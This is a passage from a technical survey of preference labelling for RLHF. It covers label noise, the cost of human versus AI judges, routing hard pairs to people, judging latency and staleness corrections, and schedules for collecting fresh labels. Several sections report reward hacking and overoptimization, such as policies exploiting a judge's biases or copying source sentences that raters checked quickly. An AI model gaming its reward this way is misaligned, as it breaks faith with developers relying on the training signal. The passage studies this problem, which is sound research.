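| Crowdworkers | $0.30 | 73% | 0.46 | $0.65 |
| Crowdworkers | $0.30 | 63% | 0.26 | $1.15 |
| Programmers | $40 | 71% | 0.42 | $95 |

Instructions that raise agreement from 63% to 73% are therefore worth buying if they add less than 77% to the price of a label. This holds only if the extra agreement comes from fewer errors, because a rule such as "always choose the longer answer" would raise agreement to 100% without improving the labels.

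### When some pairs are noisier than others

Real raters make more errors on some pairs than on others. Raters who are always right on half the pairs and guess on the other half agree on 75% of pairs, so the formula gives each label a value of 0.5. That value is correct if the developer knows which labels are guesses and ignores them. If training treats all the labels alike, the average signal is half as strong as it would be without guesses, and each label is worth only 0.5², or 0.25. In this example, knowing which pairs are hard is worth as much as doubling the number of labels.

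*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that estimates each pair's flip rate from its features. If the model of the flips is right and there is enough data, training with this loss gives the same result as training on clean labels. But the guarantee that training finds the flip rates quickly holds only if it starts from an accurate reward model or policy, and developers are collecting labels because they don't have one yet.

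The formula is also most accurate for close pairs. On a pair with a Bradley–Terry score gap of 2, randomly flipping 16% of labels reduces a label's worth to about 0.27 of an unflipped label's, because careful raters would mostly have agreed on that pair.

### Repeating labels or spreading them

With money for three labels, a developer can ask three people about one pair or one person about each of three pairs. If each label is 84% accurate, the majority of three is right 93% of the time, so the majority label is worth (2 × 0.93 − 1)², or about 0.74 of a clean label. A single label is worth (2 × 0.84 − 1)², or about 0.46, so three labels on separate pairs are worth about 1.39. Labeling separate pairs therefore gives almost twice as much information for the same money.

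Adding two more raters to the same pair would raise the label's value only from 0.74 to 0.88. Even with very poor raters, labeling one pair three times is worth less than labeling three pairs once each. As rater accuracy approaches 50%, the majority label is worth at most three quarters as much as three single labels.

This comparison ignores the cost of producing each pair. At 84% accuracy, repeating labels is better when a new pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a label. Pairs of chatbot answers cost far less than that, but asking three people about each pair may be sensible if an expert has to write each prompt or a company has only 500 real cases to learn from.

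Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, when a test set is used to find the better of two classifiers, a fixed budget is best spent on one label for each of many items rather than several labels for each of fewer items. The classifiers could be AI judges or reward models choosing between two answers. Random label errors lower both scores but don't favour either classifier, and more items make it easier to see which is better.

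*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) adds that majority votes can rank two judges in the wrong order when the answer is a matter of taste. Suppose one judge picks the wrong answer on 10 pairs where everyone agrees, and another picks the less popular answer on 20 pairs where people split 55 to 45. Compared with always picking the more popular answer, the first judge matches a randomly chosen person on 10 fewer pairs and the second on only 2 fewer, on average. But when scored against the majority vote of a very large panel, the first judge has 10 errors and the second has 20, so the judge that better matches individual users ranks lower.

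Repeated labels are still necessary for measuring agreement, since one label per item can't show how often raters differ. Developers also need them to measure how accurate a judge is, and not only which of two judges is better. If the test labels are 84% accurate, even a perfect judge will match only 84% of them. A judge that matches 75% has an estimated accuracy of (0.75 − 0.16)/0.68, or about 87%, if its errors are unrelated to the raters'. The developer needs repeated labels on part of the test set to estimate the 16% label error rate. In an audit of individual cases, such as answers that may have harmed a user, each verdict matters in itself, so second and third opinions are worth paying for.

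### Why more labels don't remove bias

Suppose 10% of pairs contain an answer with invented links, and raters always prefer that answer but judge every other pair correctly. About 100 of every 1,000 labels are then wrong, or about 100,000 of every million, all in favor of invented links. In both cases, the reward model learns that invented links are good.

If the same 10% of errors were random, each label would be worth 0.64 of a clean one, so a million labels would be worth 640,000 clean ones. Raters would agree on 82% of pairs. With the bias, they agree on every pair, so the agreement formula gives each label a value of 1, even though the bias does more damage than random errors.

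Bias soon outweighs random error as a dataset grows. Suppose a label source overstates by ten percentage points how often people prefer longer answers. An estimate from 100 labels has a random error of about five points. With 10,000 labels, the random error falls to half a point, but the bias is still ten points.

Online training can make the bias worse, because reward hacking may spread the error from 10% of the original pairs to most of the policy's answers.

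Asking several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* shows that combining votes as if the judges were independent can remain worse than the best possible method, no matter how many judges are added. The best method accounts for which judges tend to err together.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, while the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, so adding a person brings in more new information than adding another similar model. If ten judges all had errors correlated at 0.60, averaging their scores would reduce random error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent judges.

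### Is human data noisy and AI data biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has more noise but less bias than AI data. If that is right, the formula undervalues human labels relative to AI labels, because it treats all errors as random. In the AlpacaEval data, a crowdworker picked the more popular answer on an estimated 74% of pairs and GPT-4 on 79%. With these rates, the formula gives a cost per clean-equivalent label of $1.30 for the crowdworker and $0.04 for GPT-4, a ratio of 32. But if many of GPT-4's errors are systematic, buying more of its labels won't remove them.

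The evidence mostly suggests that AI labels are less noisy than human ones. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others, and found a rate of 35% for crowdworkers and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt. In AlpacaEval, however, ChatGPT's labels varied about as much as people's.

Whether human labels are biased depends on the standard. AlpacaEval uses the human majority as the standard, so people have no bias by definition. Measured against what would actually help the user, people have biases too, as with the links that didn't work. A preference for longer answers can also carry over into training. Dubois and colleagues found that when a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the average length roughly doubled, from 278 to 570 characters. Human labels have little bias if the goal is to predict what similar raters will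 choose, but they may still be wrong about facts or favor unnecessary length.

### AlpacaFarm's experiment with added noise

AlpacaFarm replaces crowdworkers with AI judges so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. But in training with human labels, raising the reward model's score improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse, while with GPT-4 labels the answers seemed to keep improving.

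To reproduce the decline, Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts, then reversed 25% of the labels at random. By the formula, the reversals alone cut each label's value to a quarter. Overoptimization was strongest when they combined the varied raters with the reversals, although it also seemed to appear with the reversals alone.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that variable labels make the reward model less accurate. Noisy labels cause it to score some answers too high, and reinforcement learning trains the policy towards those answers, so random noise in the labels can become a systematic problem.

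The experiment doesn't show that low-noise AI labels prevent overoptimization. In the GPT-4 run, the same GPT-4 prompt supplied the training labels and judged the results, so an answer that exploited that judge's biases would have counted as an improvement. In a separate test, people compared the trained models with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training labels | Share of comparisons won, judged by people |
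|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated raters with added noise | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

The model trained on noisy simulated labels did not improve on the starting model, while the one trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels gained six points. The model trained on human labels gained eleven, although those labels varied much more than GPT-4's. This fits Lambert's rule, but crowdworkers also judged the final answers. If they and the people who labelled the training data both preferred longer answers, that shared preference would have raised the human-trained model's score.

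### A two-point gain in agreement

Lee and colleagues tested how much a better judge improves the policy. They trained two summarization policies that differed only in the prompt used for AI labelling. Labels from the basic prompt had matched human labels 76.1% of the time, and labels from the detailed prompt had matched 78.0% of the time. People preferred the detailed-prompt policy's summaries in 59% of comparisons.

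The formula predicts a much smaller effect. If the agreement rates are treated as accuracies, a label's worth rises from 0.27 to 0.31, which is like having 15% more labels. That alone probably wouldn't produce a 59 to 41 win. The detailed prompt may also have changed which mistakes the judge repeated, and chance differences between training runs may have contributed. The experiment can't separate these explanations with only two policies, and Lee and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

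### Skywork-Reward-V2: AI labels guided by people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI labels to clean up 40 million public preference pairs. Fewer than 20 people, working for about nine months, checked a small share of the pairs with search engines and AI tools. AI judges labelled many more, and for each new pair they were given up to eight similar pairs that people had already verified. The researchers repeatedly trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs to label next.

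To compare labelling methods, they relabelled the verified pairs in different ways and measured agreement with the verified labels.

| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

AI judges with human guidance matched the verified labels better than AI or people alone. But the guided judges had examples from the same verified collection, while the people lacked tools that the original raters had used. The comparison therefore favours the guided judges and doesn't show that an AI judge with examples beats a person who has those tools.

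Human work improved the reward models more than AI labels alone did. In one round of the process, selecting new training pairs with AI labels alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human selection raised it by 2.3. Adding similar verified examples to the AI judge's prompt raised it by 0.9. The gain from human labels also depended on the tools people used. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for people who followed the full checking procedure.

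Adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve the reward model. If raters would have agreed on 63% of them and their only fault had been random errors, they should have helped about as much as 3 million clean pairs. The errors may have been systematic, or the pairs may have added little new information.

Training improved when Liu and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in some of the rejected pairs, those whose labels the checks had contradicted. The formula explains this because (1 − 2e)² is the same for error rates of 10% and 90%. Labels that are wrong 90% of the time are therefore as informative as labels that are wrong 10% of the time, once the developer knows to reverse them.

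### Sending the hard pairs to people

Routing uses AI labels for easy items and human labels for hard ones. An AI judge labels every item and gives each label a confidence score, and people relabel the items that score below a threshold. The gain in accuracy over using the judge alone equals the share of items sent to people multiplied by how much more accurate people are than the judge on those items.

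*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared human raters with an AI judge at marking 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The judge could search the web. It answered each item 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that matched its most common verdict. Overall, the judge was right on 87.7% of items and the human majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 items where the judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human raters were right on 71.3% and the judge on 60.5%.

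Those 280 items were 14.6% of the total, so using the human labels for them raised accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, to 89.3%. This happened even though people were less accurate than the judge overall. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same items they used to measure the gain. Showing raters the AI's search results and evidence, without its verdict, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

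For preference labels, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method in *RLTHF*. It finds likely errors in five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The pairs are ranked by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the label is reversed automatically. People check pairs with weaker disagreement.
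4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that seem most reliable.
5. The process repeats with the new reward model.

Having people label only 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, having them label 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gains were much smaller when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs.

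These accuracies are too high to have been measured against ordinary crowdworker labels. If test labels are right 84% of the time, a reward model can't be expected to match more than 84% of them. Xu and colleagues must therefore have used more consistent labels as the human standard, and a project with ordinary raters should expect smaller gains.

*VA-Judger* (2026), a project on generated video with sound, also sent difficult comparisons to people. In a test of 200 hard pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60%. If the human choices were correct and Gemini's errors were random, each of its labels on such pairs would be worth 0.04 of an error-free label. The project had people label all 9,146 hard pairs, then asked Gemini to write detailed scores that supported the human choice. It kept only the 4,436 responses that did, so the final data may leave out many cases in which people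 noticed something Gemini missed.

People can also be unreliable on hard pairs. If two raters agree only 53% of the time, a human label is worth 0.06 of a clean one, so at $0.30 per label the equivalent of one clean label costs $5. Routing pairs to people is useful where the AI judge is unreliable and people are more reliable, but the judge's confidence score only indicates the judge's reliability.

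The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify the questions where a human label would be better than an AI label. The majority of three raters was right on 62.5% of questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so sending exactly those questions to people and the rest to Sonnet would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of human help, routing averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone, even when the researchers picked the best routing rule after seeing the test results.

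Part of the reason is that Sonnet's stated confidence didn't reliably distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. When a question it got right was paired with one it got wrong, its confidence was higher for the correct answer only 73% of the time. Giving raters AI suggestions also made them less useful as a check. They were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong when they worked without help, but on only 20.6% when Sonnet offered them up to three possible answers with reasons.

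## How long feedback takes and what delay does to training

Three durations matter for a judgement. Working time is how long the judge spends on it. Turnaround, or latency, runs from when the policy finishes an answer until the developer has the label. Time to effect runs from the same point until the label has changed the policy.

Suppose a policy generates two answers on Monday. A rater compares them on Tuesday in 37 seconds, the vendor delivers the label on Friday, and the developer retrains the reward model over the weekend. The new reward model is first used in a policy update the following Monday. The working time is 37 seconds, the turnaround is four days, and the time to effect is a week. Doubling the rater's speed would barely change the turnaround or the time to effect.

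### Current timings

A reward model that only returns a score takes a fraction of a second per judgement. In a test on two H100 processors, *Think Twice* (2025) measured 0.015 seconds for a scoring model with 7 billion parameters and 0.25 seconds for one with 70 billion. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning took 5.1 to 15.9 seconds. The slowest of these was also the most accurate, averaging 84.2% across three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the 70-billion-parameter scoring model. The fastest reasoning model reached 73.9%, so it was both slower and less accurate than the large scoring model.

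Response times vary more among judges accessed through a commercial interface. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), which evaluates coding work, reports about 1.5 seconds per request for its fastest judge and about 90 seconds for its slowest.

Short judgements look much faster when a developer runs many in parallel. In *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote 50 tokens for each of 1,628 items in a total of 46 seconds. That averages about 0.03 seconds per item, but a training step that needs every score would still wait the full 46 seconds.

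Some newer AI judges work faster because they use diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, whereas conventional models write them in order. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, timed one pair of judges that share an architecture. The diffusion judge ran five to seven times faster than the conventional one on a single processor, and its agreement with people was about the same.

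Turnaround for human labels depends mostly on staffing and delivery schedules. The table's figures are based on ten crowdworkers who are already at work and each take 37 seconds per label, as in AlpacaEval, and on a contracted workforce that delivers labels every week.

| Source | Working time | Turnaround | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.015–0.25 seconds | Seconds for a batch | Next update |
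| Short AI judgement | About 1.5 seconds | Seconds to a minute for a batch | Next update |
| Long reasoning judgement | 5–90 seconds | Seconds to many minutes for a batch | Next update |
| Crowdworkers | 37 seconds | An hour for 1,000 labels | An hour, plus any reward-model training |
| Contracted workforce | 5–30 minutes | Up to a week | Over a week, with reward-model training |

### How much of a training step goes to scoring

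Simple scoring adds little time to a training step. In *ARISE* (2026), computing the rewards took 0.4 seconds of a 51.2-second GRPO step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) roughly estimates that, for a policy with 70 billion parameters, a reward model takes 5 to 8 seconds of a step lasting 50 to 75 seconds.

AI judges can take up much of the time in a training step. The training code in *CogEvol* (2026) sends 64 web pages to a judge at once and waits about 55 or 81 seconds for the scores, depending on the configuration, within a budget of 120 seconds per step. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge checks medical answers against lists of criteria. Checking every criterion took 1,457 seconds per step, or 24 minutes, even though the judge wrote only about six tokens per request. Checking only the more informative half of the criteria cut this to 735 seconds.

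A slow judge matters less when the task is slow. *Dockerless* (2026) trains coding agents whose attempts take 2,308 seconds on average. Its judge explores the program's files before scoring an attempt, which takes about three minutes, or 7.2% of the total.

Developers can also score some answers while the policy is still writing others. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), an additional scoring method lengthened a training step from 156 to 289 seconds when training waited for it, but only to 196 seconds when it ran alongside generation. *SeekJudge* (2026) takes the same approach with agents that operate a computer. Its judge processes each screenshot and action during the task, so only the final stage of judging remains when the task ends.

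Another option is to send the slow judge only the difficult comparisons. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a run with 1,536 comparisons per batch and a judge that accepted 200 requests a minute. Sending it a whole batch would have taken almost eight minutes. Instead, the reward model handled the comparisons where its uncertainty was low, and the judge received the other 92 to 276, which takes less than a minute and a half at that rate.

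### Why throughput does not cure latency

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, links the two quantities when a system runs steadily:

labels in flight = throughput × latency

At the peak rate for Llama 2, raters made about 36,000 comparisons a day. If each label took a week to come back, about 252,000 would be pending at any time. Doubling the workforce would double that number, but each label would still take a week.

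More judges shorten the wait when answers are queuing to be judged. Suppose 640 answers each need ten seconds of judging. With 64 judges working in parallel, the batch takes 100 seconds. With 640 judges, it takes ten seconds. Adding more judges doesn't reduce the time further because every answer already has its own judge, so only faster judging would help.

The minimum delay is longer when judges have to respond to one another. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models judge an answer separately and then, in one version, discuss it in turns. The separate judgments run in parallel, but each turn of the discussion has to wait for the previous one. *Reasoning Jury* warns that this may be too slow for on-policy training, though tolerable if the policy is allowed to run a few steps ahead of its data.

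### Delay measured in training steps

If each training step takes two minutes, an hour's delay lasts 30 steps, a day's lasts 720 and a week's lasts 5,040. A half-price batch job that takes its full 24 hours would return scores 720 steps late. A run of 1,000 steps takes about 33 hours, so labels that take a week would all arrive after it had finished.

A delay matters more when training steps are short. An hour covers about 129 steps of 28 seconds each, but fewer than two of the 2,274-second steps in standard GRPO training on the medical task in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. A reviewer who answers within an hour might be fast enough for the slower run but would be far too slow for the faster one.

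### What to do when a score is late

The simplest choice is to wait for the feedback before continuing training. Each update then uses scores for the current policy's outputs, but the processors are idle during the wait. If a step takes two minutes of computation and then an hour of waiting, they are idle 97% of the time.

Asynchronous training avoids such pauses by letting some processors generate answers while others update the policy, but it increases staleness. So far it has mainly been used to deal with slow answer generation rather than slow judging. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest 1% of answers can be more than ten times as long as the median, so most processors in a synchronous run finish early and wait. In a test in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a step took 97 seconds with synchronous training and 26 seconds with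 asynchronous training on the same number of processors.

The developer can instead train without the late score, either by dropping the answer or by using a quick, less accurate score. Dropping answers biases the data if the ones that take longest to score differ from the rest. For example, raters may need the most time for subtle legal questions, so the policy would learn mainly from easy ones. Using the quick score avoids that problem, but the policy then trains on that score's errors.

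The remaining choice is to use the late score when it arrives and correct for how the policy has changed in the meantime.

### Importance weighting and its limits

Ackermann and colleagues reweighted old preference labels, and importance weighting applies the same idea to single answers. Each answer's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

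Suppose the old policy gave answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current policy gives each 50% of the time. A earns a reward of 0 and B earns 1. The old answers have an average reward of 0.2. A's weight is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and B's is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the correct average for the current policy.

These weights can become very large for long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, and that answer would outweigh the rest of the batch. Developers therefore cap the weights, calculate them separately for each token, or both.

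Capping the weights makes training steadier but brings back some of the bias. In the example, a cap of 1 lowers B's weight from 2.5 to 1 and the estimated reward from 0.5 back to 0.2. The average weight falls from 1 to 0.7. Raj (2026) notes in *Retroactive Advantage Correction* that with this cap, the average weight equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two policies. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. As the policies move apart, the average weight approaches zero and late scores lose their influence. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of answer that the current policy may write but the old one never produced, because those answers have no labels.

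Clipping in PPO and GRPO has a different purpose, which is to keep updates small, and it still allows updates that move a token's probability back towards the old policy's. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale but Stable* that clipping applies only to the tokens the old policy chose, so the probabilities of all the other possible tokens can drift without triggering it. The ratios between the two policies' probabilities can also differ from 1 when the weights are identical, because the software that writes the answers and the software that trains the policy calculate probabilities slightly differently.

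### Retroactive Advantage Correction

Raj's method trains on a fast score immediately and makes up for its error later. The fast score might come from a small reward model, and the slow one from a test suite, a panel of large judges or a human reviewer. When the slow score arrives, the method adds a correction to the advantage in the next update:

correction = gain × age weight × capped importance weight × (slow score − fast score)

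Suppose the fast score was 0.7 and a slow score of 0.2 arrives 25 steps later. The difference of −0.5, multiplied by a gain of 1, an age weight of 0.975 and an importance weight of 0.8, gives a correction of −0.39. This correction leaves the earlier update in place and pushes the next one in the opposite direction.

Raj proves that these corrections add up, on average, to the total error in the fast scores. The proof assumes that every slow score arrives and receives its full weight, and that the capped importance weights average 1 and are unrelated to the size of the error. If 15% of the total weight is missing, 15% of the bias remains. Once the policy has changed, capping the weights at 1 brings their average below 1, so the result holds only approximately in real training.

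The main experiment uses a decision problem with three states and two actions, small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. Bias here means the distance between the learned policy and the best one. Two sources return scores slowly, with a mean delay of 25 steps.

| Treatment of slow scores | Remaining bias | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.045 | 1× |
| Wait for them | 0.0017 | 26× |
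| Correct later, halving the weight for each step of delay | 0.034 | 1.2× |
| Retroactive Advantage Correction | 0.0009 | 1× |

Waiting for scores makes training take 26 times as long, because each step of work comes with 25 steps of waiting. In the third row, the correction discounts late scores too quickly. After five steps, a score has only 3% of its original weight, so most of its information is lost.

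The correction was about as accurate as waiting and took no extra time. Waiting reduced the bias by a factor of 27 (95% confidence interval 20 to 99), and the correction reduced it by a factor of 48 (21 to 151), so the correction was not clearly more accurate. Without the age weight, it did exactly as well as waiting.

Applying this result to language models is much harder. The experiment held the policy fixed while it waited for the slow scores, so every importance weight was 1. It therefore didn't test what makes late scores difficult to use, which is that the policy changes before they arrive. The benefit also shrank in larger problems, with the average reduction in bias falling from a factor of 17.9 with three states and two actions to 4.7 with 20 states and eight actions.

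Raj ran a smaller test on 500 answers from a fixed Llama 3 model instead of training a language model end to end. The test compared the corrected advantages with those that immediate slow scores would have given. With a constant delay of five steps, the correction reduced the error by a factor of 1.38. With two kinds of variable delay, the error hardly changed (factors of 0.96 and 1.02). The fast scorer had random weights, so it was much worse than any a developer would use. The test also added each correction to the advantage of a later answer to a different prompt, which might reward or penalise the wrong answer in real training.

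### How much staleness training can tolerate

Recent experiments, mostly on mathematics problems, suggest that a few steps of staleness do little harm but that eight can be harmful. Hu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with staleness limited to three steps. Over 100 steps, its reward stayed close to that of synchronous training, and the system processed up to 2.12 times as many tokens per second. Another method ended with a lower reward even though its data was only one step old, so staleness alone doesn't determine the result.

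In tests by Li and colleagues, higher limits on staleness slowed early learning, and a limit of eight slowed it most. They distinguish staleness that builds up while the policy generates an answer from staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits for training. A late judgement adds to the second kind.

One remedy is to discard some finished answers when too many are waiting, starting with those that have waited longest or whose probabilities have changed most. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.1% with synchronous training, 36.3% with ordinary asynchronous training and 41.3% with this filter. Discarding answers is reasonable when scores cost almost nothing, but it would be much harder to justify after paying an expert $25 to judge each one.

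Yang and colleagues compared lags of one and eight steps in otherwise identical runs. The benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with a lag of one. With a lag of eight, it rose to about 0.34, then fell to 0.14 by step 449. Stopping the comparison at the peak would have made the longer lag look better.

To prevent such collapses, they tighten PPO's clipping range for the roughly 10% of tokens whose probabilities have changed most. Combined with a technique that keeps the model's internal routing consistent, this gave a best score of 34.8% at a lag of eight, close to the 35.8% at a lag of one. These are peak scores, so they don't show how stable the runs were afterwards.

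The tolerable lag also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models and, every 8, 16 or 32 updates, sent new weights to the processors that generated the answers. Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest learning rate at which training remained stable.

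| Updates between synchronisations | Rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapsed | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Stable |
| 32 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

A lower learning rate can also postpone a collapse without preventing it. In the unstable Llama runs, cutting the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁷ increased the number of updates before the collapse from 64 to 320. At an interval of 32, the larger Llama model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates when the rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸ or lower.

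These results can be used to estimate how far human delays would lower the stable learning rate. With an interval of 32, the data is 15.5 updates old on average. If only the average lag matters, as in the simplified model that Song and colleagues use to explain their results, an hour's delay (30 steps) would require about half the learning rate that was stable at that interval. A week's delay (5,040 steps) would require about 1/325 of the rate at that interval, and the policy would hardly change during a normal run. The estimate for a week is only a rough guide, because it goes far beyond the lags they tested and their runs used no special correction for staleness.

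### What theory predicts for delayed comparisons

Dueling bandits are a mathematical model of learning from preferences in which a learner chooses two options each round and finds out which one wins. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which results arrive after a random delay and the learner discards any that take more than M rounds.

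They measure performance by regret, which is how far the chosen options fall short of the best one, added up over all T rounds. When an option's score is a weighted sum of d known features, their bound is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

regret ≤ (M / ρ) × d × √T

Here ρ is the share of results that arrive in time. Doubling the waiting window or halving ρ doubles the bound. Average regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√T, so offsetting either change takes four times as many rounds.

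A longer window increases M, but it also increases ρ because it catches more results, so M/ρ can rise or fall. If a window of 10 rounds catches 50% of results, M/ρ is 20. Extending it to 15 rounds and catching 90% lowers the ratio to 16.7, but extending it to 30 rounds to catch 95% raises it to 31.6. These ratios compare worst-case guarantees, so the windows may rank differently in actual performance.

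The method initially counts a missing result as a loss for the first option, then multiplies the wins that arrive by 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of results that arrive. If the first option wins 60% of comparisons and 80% of results arrive, the method records a win for it in 48% of all rounds. Multiplying by 1.25 restores the correct 60%.

This correction works only if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that 70% of the first option's wins arrive in time and 95% of its losses do. If 80% of all results still arrive in time, the corrected estimate of its win rate is 52.5%, when the true rate is 60%. A similar error could occur with human raters if one kind of answer takes longer to check.

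The theory also assumes that the options' true scores stay the same, so a late comparison is as informative about its pair as an immediate one. This is reasonable for labels that train a reward model, which learns those scores. A late direct reward is harder to use, because the policy has changed since it generated the answer.

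## How often fresh human labels are needed

Developers collect human labels on one of three schedules. In offline collection, people compare answers from the starting policy before reinforcement learning begins, and they never judge the answers the policy writes during it. In periodic collection, people label a large set of answers, the developer trains a new reward model and policy, and the new policy writes the answers for the next round. Online collection repeats this cycle with small batches, so the reward model and policy change only slightly between batches.

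Fresh labels cover the answers that the current policy gives. If the policy drifts towards 1,000-word answers, for example, training on fresh labels can make the reward model score those answers lower.

### Experiments with real raters

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected labels while simulated robots and game-playing programs were training. Contractors compared video clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Labelling during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

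Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried the same with the language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and found that the benefit depended on the task. Policies trained to make text more cheerful or more descriptive did about equally well with 5,000 offline or 5,000 online labels. When policies were trained to write summaries with 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of that gap, since on 60% of the Reddit posts raters also preferred a policy with 30,000 online labels to the one with 60,000.

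Online collection also made it harder to check the raters' work. By the time the labelling company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. The summarization policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, probably because raters could check copied text quickly. Ziegler and colleagues didn't catch this during training, and they concluded that collecting labels in batches was the right compromise.

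Anthropic adopted rounds for its 2022 assistant, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that both Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the cycle weekly. To test whether fresh labels helped beyond adding more data, Anthropic trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other used about 15,000 of those, about 15,000 comparisons of answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and about 15,000 comparisons of answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the RLHF policies' answers and how much from the answers the reward model picked.

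As with Llama 2, pairs from the improved policies were harder to judge. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the final reward model matched the human choice on 74% of pairs from the early models but only 67% of those from the RLHF policies. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so Anthropic showed crowdworkers answers from several versions of the policy at once.

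The benefit of extra rounds may shrink quickly. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with 1,000 prompts each. For most methods, gains diminished after the third round. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones, so old labels remain useful. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the labels instead of human raters, so the best number of rounds may differ in a real project.

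### DeepMind's comparison of the three schedules

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, compares all three schedules using a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The training prompts cover writing, coding, mathematics and other common tasks, and each gets one preference label. The online version repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
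2. The code picks two answers per prompt and obtains a choice between them.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 choices.
4. The updated reward model scores the answers. The policy trains on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.
5. The policy writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts and trains on the reward model's scores for these, without new labels.

Each cycle therefore produces 2,048 answers but needs only 64 labels, or one for every 32 answers.

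The most efficient version chooses the pairs in step 2 by how uncertain the reward model is about them. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights, to estimate the probability that one answer will beat the other. The code picks the pair for which these estimates vary most. If half the networks estimate 90% and half estimate 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is right. If all 100 estimate 50%, the variance is zero. Every network then rates the two answers as equally likely to win, so a label would do little to improve the estimates.

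One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."
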